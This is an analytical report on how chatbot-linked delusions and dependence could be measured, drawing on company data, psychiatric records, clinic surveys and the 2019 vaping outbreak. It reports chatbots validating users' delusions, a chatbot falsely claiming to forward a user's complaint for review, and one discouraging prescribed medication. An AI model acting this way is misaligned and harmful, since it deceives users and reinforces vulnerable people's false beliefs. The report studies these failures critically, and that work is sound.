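The people using ChatGPT are changing too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries. A rate can rise or fall because the mix of users has changed, even if the chatbot affects each group as before. Publishing rates by age group and country would help show when this has happened.

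In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teens used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. The average of under 15 minutes a day is not very reassuring, because an average can stay low even when a few teens use ChatGPT heavily. If 2% of teens spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average.

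OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those chats might have ended anyway. To find out whether the reminders work, OpenAI would need to withhold them from a random group of similar conversations and compare the two groups.

### What Anthropic found

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude typically agreed emphatically with claims that the user was under surveillance or had a divine identity, and the user built on each confirmation. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

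Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval: 0.045% to 0.052%). Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held their distorted belief when the conversation ended. Actualized distortion of actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations and often involved regret over a message that Claude had written.

The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all use, so the overall rate can fall because more programmers start using the product. If programming conversations tripled and nothing else changed, a rate of 0.076% would fall to about 0.042%, even though the number of severe conversations stayed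 the same.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for longer. The researchers therefore used more than 500,000 rated conversations to study changes over the previous year. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

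The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months, and one might expect a new model to have a more sudden effect. High-risk topics became more common during the year, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

A better model could even produce such a rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, or 2%. If 400 users no longer leave a thumbs-down because Claude has stopped making simple coding mistakes, the same 20 conversations become 3.3% of the remaining 600. A company that wants to study trends should plan in advance to keep a random sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protection, instead of relying on the ones users chose to rate.

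User ratings are a poor way to detect these harms. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users gave lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on complaints might therefore learn about regretted actions, such as sending an embarrassing text message, but miss delusions.

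High ratings for harmful conversations could also affect training, because companies use people's preferences to teach models how to respond. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one of the models Anthropic uses to predict those preferences. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not substantially increase disempowering responses, but it did not reduce them either, so training on its scores alone would probably not fix the problem.

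### Can the severe ratings be trusted?

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as correct when the human chose "moderate". The two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time.

Both percentages also combine all seven scales, so they are a poor guide to the false positive rate at the severe level of any one scale. About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) were rated as having severe reality distortion potential. The detailed classifier rated 110,233 conversations, so if it wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false positives, nearly the whole total. A sample of 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate, because even if the sample contained no such errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6%.

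The 50 conversations were also unrepresentative. All were in English and had been rated by users, and the researchers deliberately included many that looked serious. That gave them more severe cases to check, but the error rate in ordinary conversations could be quite different. A more informative test would have people read a few hundred conversations that the classifier rated severe, with the users' permission, and report how many they agreed were severe.

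The evidence for the actualized ratings is even weaker. The researchers adjusted the classifier's instructions until its output matched their judgment on a handful of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have flagged many more conversations. It's true that the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.048%, the share of conversations flagged. But a false-positive rate of only 0.03% would still make about 60% of those flags wrong. The narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance variation from sampling conversations, not for the classifier's mistakes.

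The figures can also miss cases. A user who acts on a false belief may never mention it to Claude, so the researchers think their figures for actualized distortion are probably too low. They could be right, but false flags raise the figures, so it depends on how many of the flags are false.

The severe level also covers more than delusions, so 0.076% is not an estimate of how often Claude reinforces delusions. The level includes fabricated information, so a chatbot that invented a court case for a student's essay might receive the same rating as one that told a user he was a prophet. Confidently confirming a conspiracy theory also counts as severe under the guide, so the case of the woman who believes the Moon landings were staged could be included too. Yet one of the guide's examples of a moderate case is a chatbot that encourages a user's fear that a neighbor is spying through the television.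 Fabrication was uncommon in the group summaries, so it may not inflate the total much.

### The user's symptoms and the model's response

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, however well ChatGPT responded to them. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not that person was ill.

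A company needs to track how many users show symptoms separately from how many have delusions that the chatbot reinforces, because the two counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis and the chatbot reinforces delusions in 140 of them. If a new version reduced the 140 to 35 but left the 700 unchanged, the count of symptoms would not reflect the improvement. Ending every conversation that mentioned voices or spies would lower the count of symptoms even if users were just as ill.

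Anthropic's ratings do not fully separate Claude's behavior from the user's. According to the guide, one mark of a severe case is that the user rarely or never pushes back. If new users were more suspicious, the rate of severe cases might fall even if Claude gave the same answers.

OpenAI did measure ChatGPT's responses separately from users' symptoms, but its results depend heavily on the method. It estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unwanted responses about severe mental health symptoms by 65% in real use, compared with the August version. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer unwanted responses from the updated model than from an older one, GPT-4o. On an automated test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by nearly 90%.

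OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it reports the 65% reduction but no starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad response.

Researchers outside the companies can also examine the model's side of the conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, with a language model judging which worrying behaviors the chatbots show. It found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals. A test like this can compare models without waiting for new users to be harmed, but a transcript can't show how the person would have reacted to a better answer.

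### Messages, conversations, users and months

Companies report some rates per message, some per conversation and some per weekly user. These rates can give very different impressions of the same events, especially when a few people account for much of the use.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from the logs of 19 people, an average of about 250 conversations and more than 20,000 messages per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been extremely long. Someone who read one typical conversation would see very little of what happened to the person.

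A rate per message gives most weight to people who write a lot. If one spiraling user goes from 500 to 1,000 messages a week, the number of flagged messages might double even though no one else is affected. Message counts are useful for estimating how often a model responds badly, but this weighting makes them unreliable for estimating how many people are in trouble.

A rate per user avoids this problem but can make heavy use look like harm. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and the company counts anyone with at least one flag. If the errors are independent, a person with 10 harmless conversations has a 1% chance of at least one false flag, while a person with 250 has a 22% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). The retired translator could be counted just because he talks to the chatbot so often.

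Weekly figures also don't show how long problems last. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, they could be the same people all year or different people every week. If the group of users stays fixed, the share who show signs at some point in the year could be anywhere from 0.07% to 3.6% (52 × 0.07%). For a billion users, that is between 700,000 and 36 million people. A company could narrow this range by reporting how many of the users flagged in one week were also flagged the week before, and how many had never been flagged before.

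To detect dependence or delusions, it is often most useful to look at a person's conversations over weeks or months. In 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks for nearly a month to believe that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who had led safety projects at OpenAI, analyzed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A single flag could easily be a mistake, but a long series from one account deserves a closer look.

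When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was passing the conversation on for review. A company could find some serious cases, without diagnosing anyone, by searching its logs for users trying to report a problem through the chatbot.

Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring how many exchanges pass before the first high-risk sign appears, and how that number changes with the chatbot's settings. They would also track whether the chatbot challenges a false belief and whether the user still considers evidence against it. Many existing tests use about five exchanges, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds over days or weeks.

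A company could extend this approach across conversations by keeping a running score for each user, much as a CUSUM chart does for a hospital. The score might rise when the chatbot confirmed a strange belief or the user reported not sleeping, and fall after ordinary conversations. A novelist writing about a conspiracy would still trigger false alarms week after week, because the system would misread each conversation in the same way. The company would also have to hold sensitive information about people who had never asked it to monitor their health. Storing only the score and deleting the text would reduce the privacy risk but make a wrong score harder to correct.

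### Which usage patterns might indicate dependence?

A company can't tell the bookkeeper from the translator by hours of use, so it would have to look for both changes in a person's habits and signs of lost control.

| Pattern | What the company might see | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Night use | Conversations move later, and the long overnight gap disappears | Shift work, travel or a new baby |
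| Displacement | The user mentions skipping work or avoiding friends to keep chatting | Friends have moved away, or the user is joking |
| Failed attempts to stop | The user deletes the app or cancels a subscription, then soon returns | A new phone, or a need to save money |
| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Repeated attempts to log in, or panic about message limits | An urgent deadline |

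Night use is the easiest of these to measure, but it is weak evidence on its own. Lost sleep can accompany dependence, mania or an unrelated worry, and the company knows only when the person was typing. Failed attempts to stop are closer to the definition of companion dependence, because they suggest the person wanted to use the chatbot less and couldn't.

The content of messages can reveal more than their timing. Sharma and colleagues grouped 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about 0.26% of their sample. Some users asked Claude for permission before everyday activities such as showering, dismissed help from family or therapists, or worried about running out of messages. In a separate group of conversations, people described the AI as their only emotional outlet, and about half of them called this a problem but carried on.

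A company could test whether any of these patterns predicts dependence by inviting users with and without the pattern to answer the same questionnaire, as OpenAI and MIT did for emotional use of ChatGPT in 2025. If 40 of 100 people who had shifted their chats to nighttime met the definition of dependence, compared with 2 of 100 similar users who hadn't, the pattern would be useful. It would be even more useful if it appeared several weeks before people reported having a problem. The company should also survey people who have stopped using the app, since some may have stopped because it was harming them.

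### Checking the company's work

Companies choose most of what they publish about their chatbots' conversations, at least where no law requires disclosure. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's warning that companies tend to release analyses that make them look good. The published numbers may still be accurate, but a company that found a worrying increase might be slower to publish it.

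Outsiders can test a detector by posing as users in trouble. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, did this with the teen version of ChatGPT, which is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and that no alerts arrived.

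OpenAI disputes the result. According to Geo News, the company said that linking the accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If the system waits for a history of such conversations before sending an alert, it may produce fewer false alarms but could miss a teenager whose crisis develops in one evening.

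This was a small test of parental alerts, not of the classifiers that OpenAI uses to estimate prevalence. But a company could measure the sensitivity of such classifiers in the same way, by letting independent researchers plant a few hundred realistic cases and reporting how many it detected. Planted cases would probably be easier to recognize than real ones, because actors tend to say what is expected.

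### What the logs show best, and what they miss

The company that runs a chatbot knows more about a person's exposure to it than any health system does. A psychiatrist might learn that a patient talked to an AI "a lot", while the company can look up how many messages the patient sent, when they sent them, which version of the model answered and what it said. If the company randomly chooses who gets a new version first, it can also compare those users with those still on the old version over the same weeks.

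Telemetry is also much faster. In a sample like Anthropic's, with about 1,140 severe conversations a week, a 10% rise would mean 114 more the following week. That is about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such weeks, so an analyst would have good reason to investigate. Detecting a rise of less than 4% in psychotic disorders from the regional health records discussed earlier would take nearly twelve years. This comparison slightly overstates telemetry's advantage, because several severe conversations may come from the same person, which makes the weekly count more variable. More importantly, worrying conversations can become more common without a rise in illness.

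The logs still lack diagnoses and most of what happens offline, including recovery. If the bookkeeper starts seeing her sister again, she may never mention it to the chatbot.

Many people also use more than one chatbot. In Anthropic's study, some users cited other AI systems' answers as further proof of their cosmic identities, and others had plans to move an AI companion from one platform to another. If a company made its chatbot less likely to play along, some of its most troubled users might switch to a rival. If they did, the company would see less harm in its own data, even if those users were no better off.

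People who stop using a chatbot are just as hard to interpret. Someone who has lost interest, someone who has recovered and someone who is in a psychiatric ward may all appear in the logs as an account with no new messages. A weekly rate counts only active users, so it leaves out all three. A sudden silence after weeks of intense use might be a warning sign, but the company would need information from outside its own product to know what it meant.

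## What have clinics and hospital records shown?

Psychiatric records contain diagnoses, which company logs lack. They often describe how the illness began, and they may continue long after the patient has stopped using a chatbot. Two research groups, one in Denmark and one in the United States, have searched large collections of these records for harm connected with chatbots, and both found a small number of cases.

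### Two searches of patient records

The Danish researchers, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University, used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. Petrova (2026) describes their method in *AI and mental health*. Nearly 54,000 people received care from these services between September 2022 and June 2025, and staff wrote more than ten million notes about them. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read these notes for signs that a chatbot had contributed to the patient's symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion.

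In the notes, the researchers identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The largest group was 11 patients whose delusions had apparently worsened. Six had suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about ways to harm themselves, and five had eating disorders and used chatbots to fixate on calories. The remaining cases included mania and compulsive checking. Another 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

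The American search was at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the center gave mental health care to 215,712 patients between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having AI psychosis.

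An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains how the researchers chose these patients. They searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that were unrelated to AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the remaining notes, which covered 73 patients. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Someone can believe that an AI controls the television without ever having used a chatbot. Counting every delusion about AI would have given 56 cases, twice as many.

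The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played. In 18 of the 28 cases (64%) it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms, and in six (21%) it was the "object" of the delusion. In the other four, it was a "catalyst" that set off new symptoms or a "co-author" of the delusion. Most of the Vanderbilt evidence therefore concerns people who were already becoming ill. But old notes make it hard to tell an amplifier from a catalyst, because they may omit the first weeks of poor sleep and suspicion. The study also covers only one medical center, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

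For 61% of the patients with AI psychosis, the episode was their first, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. The 61% figure is based on only 28 patients, so the true share could be from about 42% to 76%. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are looking for explanations of what is happening to them, and that a chatbot readily supplies some.

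Record-keeping might explain part of this difference. A psychiatrist who meets a patient for the first time usually asks in detail about recent months, and so is more likely to learn about chatbot use than one who has treated a patient for ten years. First episodes would then appear more often in the group with documented use. However, the 17 patients with neutral use also had documented use, and significantly fewer of them were in a first episode, so record-keeping is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

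Some psychiatrists have seen no such patients. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of them after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* describes a psychosis specialist who had heard of cases but not treated one, and had only just begun asking patients about chatbots.

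These accounts are consistent with Vanderbilt's numbers. The 28 cases amount to about one every six weeks for the entire medical center. If the same rate applied elsewhere, about 94% of psychiatrists with 500 patients would have had no cases over the period.

### Two rates of 0.07%

The 38 Danish patients were 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched. OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania among weekly ChatGPT users is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence.

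OpenAI's figure covers one week, while the Danish figure covers almost three years. OpenAI's is a share of ChatGPT users, most of whom are presumably not psychiatric patients, and the Danish one is a share of psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI also counted signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT had made the person worse. The Danish researchers counted only patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed. If they had counted every patient with signs of illness, their rate would have been many times higher, because psychosis and mania are among the main reasons people see a psychiatrist. Their figure also includes harms such as disordered eating, and it falls to 0.02% if only delusions are counted.

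Even within the Danish data, the result depends heavily on the denominator. The same 38 cases make up 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot. That figure is no better an estimate of risk, because staff are more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem.

Calculating a useful rate would require the number of patients who used chatbots and the number who were harmed, including those whose harm nobody recorded. Suppose 15,000 of the Danish patients had used a chatbot and staff had recorded one in ten cases of harm. There would have been 380 cases among 15,000 users, or 2.5%. The records don't show whether these assumptions are close to the truth.

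Vanderbilt's 0.013% has a similar problem, because its denominator includes patients treated for anxiety, depression and other conditions, although only patients with psychosis could qualify as cases. If one patient in twenty had psychosis, the rate among those patients would be 0.26%.

### What the notes leave out

A chatbot appears in a patient's notes only if the subject comes up and staff think it worth recording. Petrova points out that doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask about chatbots. Staff mentioned one in the notes of 126 of nearly 54,000 patients, or 0.23%.

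Clinics that ask patients about chatbot use find far more of it than patients' notes show. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, added a question to the routine questionnaire for new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany. Of the 812 patients who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. That is about 130 times the share of Danish patients whose notes mention a chatbot. The German patients had different illnesses and answered between October 2025 and March 2026, when more people used chatbots, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

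Patients may not mention their chatbot use. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about a fifth had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody. Respondents who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have used a chatbot this way. Many doctors have therefore probably treated such patients without knowing it.

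*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, points out that a patient may also admit to using a chatbot but leave out what was said. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of total insomnia and bizarre behavior. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Without the phone, her doctors might have recorded a psychotic episode without learning about the chatbot.

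The choice of search terms creates more gaps. The Danish search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. At Vanderbilt, the keyword "ChatGPT" matched in just over half of the AI psychosis cases, so a search for that name alone would have found far fewer. Broad terms such as "AI", which doctors also use as an abbreviation for a leaking heart valve, catch more cases but give the raters more irrelevant notes to read.

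All these gaps make the counts too low. If the gaps stayed the same size, the counts could still give early warning of a rise, but publicity makes staff more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer. The number of Danish notes about harmful chatbot use rose over the study period, and in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. Østergaard also thinks that the known cases are only a small share of the total. If both are true, the trend is very hard to interpret. For example, if 1,000 patients a year came to harm and the share that staff recorded grew from 2% to 6%, recorded cases would triple from 20 to 60 with no change in harm.

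Researchers could partly check for this by also counting mentions of harmless use. If notes about patients using ChatGPT to plan meals or write job applications increased as fast as notes about delusions, growing use and awareness would be the more likely explanation. This check would fail if news coverage led staff to record only worrying cases.

### Asking every patient

Sentinel surveillance avoids many of these problems. Health officials choose a set of clinics, which all collect the same information and report it on a regular schedule. For delusions, the obvious choices are early-psychosis clinics, which treat people in or near their first episode, and emergency departments, which see people in crisis. Staff would ask every new patient the same question, whether or not they suspected a chatbot was involved.

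The Essen study shows that this is practical. Its first question took a few seconds to answer, and only patients who said yes were asked more. The follow-up questions revealed things that a search of notes would probably have missed. Of the 197 users who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful.

Of the 1,048 patients in Diel and colleagues' study, 236 skipped the main question. Depending on how many of them had used chatbots for their mental health, the overall share of users could be anywhere from 23% to 46%. The researchers predicted from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5% of those who skipped the question were users, but this method would not detect patients who skipped it out of embarrassment.

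Essen's questions were about use, and a sentinel network would also need to ask about harm. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* offers a possible set of questions, covering how and why a patient uses AI, attachment to it, beliefs and risks, and effects on daily life. A network could start with one question, such as whether the patient had discussed their current worries with a chatbot in the past three months, and ask the longer set only of patients who answered yes.

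Each month, a clinic would report how many new patients it had seen, how many it had asked, how many had used a chatbot, and how many met the case definition. It would report even when it had found no cases, because finding none among 50 patients asked is useful information. Without a report, no one could tell whether the clinic had found no cases or had not asked.

Suppose 20 early-psychosis clinics each see 10 new patients a month, or 600 a quarter in total. If 36 of them (6%) met the definition in one quarter and 60 (10%) in the next, the increase would be about 2.6 times its standard error, and officials would have good reason to investigate. They would detect the problem much sooner this way than by waiting for a rise in all psychotic disorders, because the clinics have already separated the relevant cases from the rest.

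Wider chatbot use could still explain a rise, even if chatbots have no effect on patients, because more people who become psychotic will have used one beforehand. The clinics should therefore also report patients who used a chatbot without apparent harm, as Vanderbilt did with its neutral group. The network can't give a rate for all users because it covers only people who reach certain clinics.

Early-psychosis clinics would also miss most cases of dependence on companion chatbots. The bookkeeper has no reason to visit one, but she might go to a psychotherapy clinic like the one in Essen because she was depressed or in trouble at work. Staff there could identify her by asking whether she had tried and failed to cut down her chatbot use, but no search for a diagnosis would find her.

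### How doctors noticed vaping injuries in 2019

Doctors have sometimes noticed that a consumer product was causing harm before any surveillance system detected it. In the first week of July 2019, three teenagers with similar, dangerous lung injuries arrived at the Children's Hospital of Wisconsin. According to WisContext's *Meet The Wisconsin Doctors Who Uncovered The Vaping Illness Outbreak* (2019), Lynn D'Andrea was the only lung specialist on duty that holiday week, so she saw all three. If several specialists had shared the work, each might have seen only one puzzling patient.

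TMJ4's *National vaping crisis alert began with local doctors* reports that the doctors then ruled out a virus and went back to the hospital's checklists of admission questions. All of these patients had vaped.

On 10 July, the state health department learned of five such adolescents, according to *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Among Clusters of Patients* (Pray, Atti and colleagues, 2020). By 5 August, it had confirmed 11 cases, according to *Cases of lung disease reported among teens* (Wisconsin Department of Health Services, 2019). *Characteristics of a Multistate Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with E-cigarette Use* (Perrine, Pickens and colleagues, 2019) reports 805 cases, 12 of them fatal, in 46 states and one territory by 24 September, eleven weeks after the first notification.

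Investigators then narrowed down the exposure. Of 86 patients interviewed in Illinois and Wisconsin, 87% had vaped products containing THC, the main psychoactive ingredient of cannabis (Ghinai, Pray and colleagues, 2019, *E-cigarette Product Use, or Vaping, Among Persons with Associated Lung Injury*). Researchers later identified vitamin E acetate as a possible cause (Belok, Parikh and colleagues, 2020, *E-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury*).

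The vaping outbreak was easier to notice than harm from chatbots for several reasons. Severe lung injury is very unusual in healthy teenagers, so three cases in a week were alarming, while any large psychiatric hospital expects new cases of psychosis. The lung injury showed up on a scan. It also developed quickly once symptoms began. Patients went to hospital after a median of six days, and 91% were hospitalized. Delusions linked to chatbots can develop over months, and some people who have them never see a doctor. Even so, some of the vaping cases occurred between April and June, before anyone had recognized the pattern.

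Vaping was also much less common than chatbot use is now. Perrine and colleagues cite a survey in which 20.8% of US high school students vaped in 2018. If five teenagers were admitted for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them vaped would be about 0.208⁵, or one in 2,600. About half of US adults use a chatbot, so the chance that five adults with psychosis all use one would be about 0.5⁵, or one in 32, by the same calculation. A hospital that sees many patients would regularly find such groups by chance.

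A cluster of cases is more informative when investigators ask about a rarer behavior. If only 2% of comparable patients had spent whole nights discussing a secret mission with a chatbot, two or three patients who had done so would stand out. Investigators would also want to know which chatbot and version each patient had used, just as they needed to know what was in the vaping cartridges. Chatbot use can be easier to trace than vaping was, because a patient may still have the full conversation, whereas many vaping patients did not know what they had inhaled.

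### Grading the cases

In late August 2019, US health officials sent every state a case definition and standard forms for reporting the lung injuries. According to Perrine and colleagues, a case required vaping in the 90 days before symptoms began, a scan showing lung injury, and no other plausible diagnosis. Officials called a case confirmed if tests found no infection, and probable if infection was present but did not seem to be the only cause, or if doctors had not tested for it. This let states report uncertain cases separately from confirmed ones.

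A similar system for delusions could grade separately how good the evidence is that a chatbot reinforced the delusion and whether something else could explain the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a case that shows why one grade isn't enough. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected.

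In his transcript, ChatGPT told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused it at first, citing the chatbot's advice. The evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions is about as strong as it could be, but Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had already taken the more likely cause of the episode. Labelling the case simply "confirmed" would hide that uncertainty, and excluding it because of the drugs would omit a well-documented failure by the chatbot.

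The table applies the two grades to this case and three others.

| Patient | Evidence that a chatbot reinforced the delusion | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Man described by Shah and Morrin | Confirmed by a transcript | Heavy drug use, the more likely cause |
| Girl described by Aquilina | Confirmed by messages her parents found | Perhaps a physical illness, since she had a fever and confusion |
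| The delivery driver, if his brother remembers the messages but nobody has kept them | Probable | None known, if drug tests are clear |
| A Vanderbilt patient with delusions about AI but no documented use | None | Not relevant, because this is not a case |

"Confirmed" would mean that someone had seen the chatbot reinforce the belief, not that the chatbot caused the illness. Clinics would need to apply the grades consistently, so several raters should grade the same records before the network starts and publish how often they agree.

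The highest grade would require transcripts, which few clinics collect now. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Patients could decline to share their logs, so a network should report how many were asked and how many agreed.

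### Scanning emergency visits automatically

Syndromic surveillance requires less work from staff. According to CDC's *Mental Health*, emergency departments in the United States send health departments data on each visit, including the main complaint, diagnosis codes and location but not the patient's name. Software can then count the visits that match a set of words or codes, often within days.

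During the vaping outbreak, this system was better at tracking the problem than at discovering it. *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use* reports that visits related to vaping rose sharply in August 2019, peaked in September and then declined. The Wisconsin doctors had already raised the alarm in July. Once officials knew what to look for, the automatic counts gave them a quick indication of whether the outbreak was growing. Individual case reports were slower, and Perrine and colleagues warned that an apparent fall in cases over the most recent three or four weeks was partly due to late reports.

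The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, also publishes monthly figures on mental health visits. *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists the conditions the CDC tracks, including anxiety, depression, bipolar disorders and schizophrenia spectrum disorders. The list does not include chatbot use, and as of late 2026 no public system appears to count mentions of chatbots in emergency visits.

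Existing totals of mental health emergency visits are too broad to reveal a rare harm. In early 2026, these visits made up a little over 5,000 of every 100,000 emergency visits. Random variation alone would change a count of that size by about 70, so 20 extra visits linked to chatbots would go unnoticed.

Searching the text for "ChatGPT" would narrow the count but probably miss most cases. A nurse records the reason for a visit in a few words, which for the delivery driver might be "not sleeping, paranoid". The chatbot might come up hours later, when the patient talks to a psychiatrist, or not at all. A yes-or-no box about chatbots on the emergency department's mental health form would solve much of this problem, provided that staff asked every patient and the form also recorded when they had not asked.

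## What can reports from users and families add?

The delivery driver's brother knew about the traffic lights and the lost sleep before any hospital did. He might tell a friend or search the web for advice, but then nobody responsible for the chatbot would hear about it. Spontaneous reporting lets anyone who suspects that a product has harmed someone send in a voluntary report, without a diagnosis or proof.

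Governments already collect reports about many other products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to American systems for vaccine side effects, vehicle defects and cyberattacks, and calls a reporting system a first step toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. For chatbots, most reporting depends on volunteers. Most people have never heard of the websites that collect accounts of chatbot harm, as Reiter pointed out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (April 2026).

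Spontaneous reports can reveal harms that no researcher thought to look for, because the person reporting decides what to mention. However, they are a poor way to measure how common a harm is.

### Accounts collected by a support group

The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, collects accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed accounts submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, removed duplicates and accounts with too little detail, leaving 95 from users and 90 from other people, mainly relatives and partners.

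Pairs of clinicians coded the 185 accounts and found delusions in 102 (55%). Of those 102 accounts, 50 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

Everyone in the study had gone looking for a place to report harm, so the 55% figure can't tell us how common delusions are among chatbot users. Chatbots may also have validated more than 50 of the 102 delusions, because some people may not have thought to mention validation and many relatives had probably never read the conversations.

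The clinicians often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters gave the same answer for 70.8% of accounts. Kappa was 0.52, which means they achieved roughly half of the possible improvement on chance agreement (about 39%, calculated from these two figures). A third rater settled the disagreements. Agreement was better on concrete events, such as admission to hospital (0.74), and worse on whether the person had a new mental illness or had recovered (0.35 for each). A short account written months later usually shows whether someone went to hospital, but it may not show how firmly they held a belief.

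### What relatives noticed and users didn't

The two groups of reporters described quite different things.

| Feature | Accounts from users | Accounts from relatives and others |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
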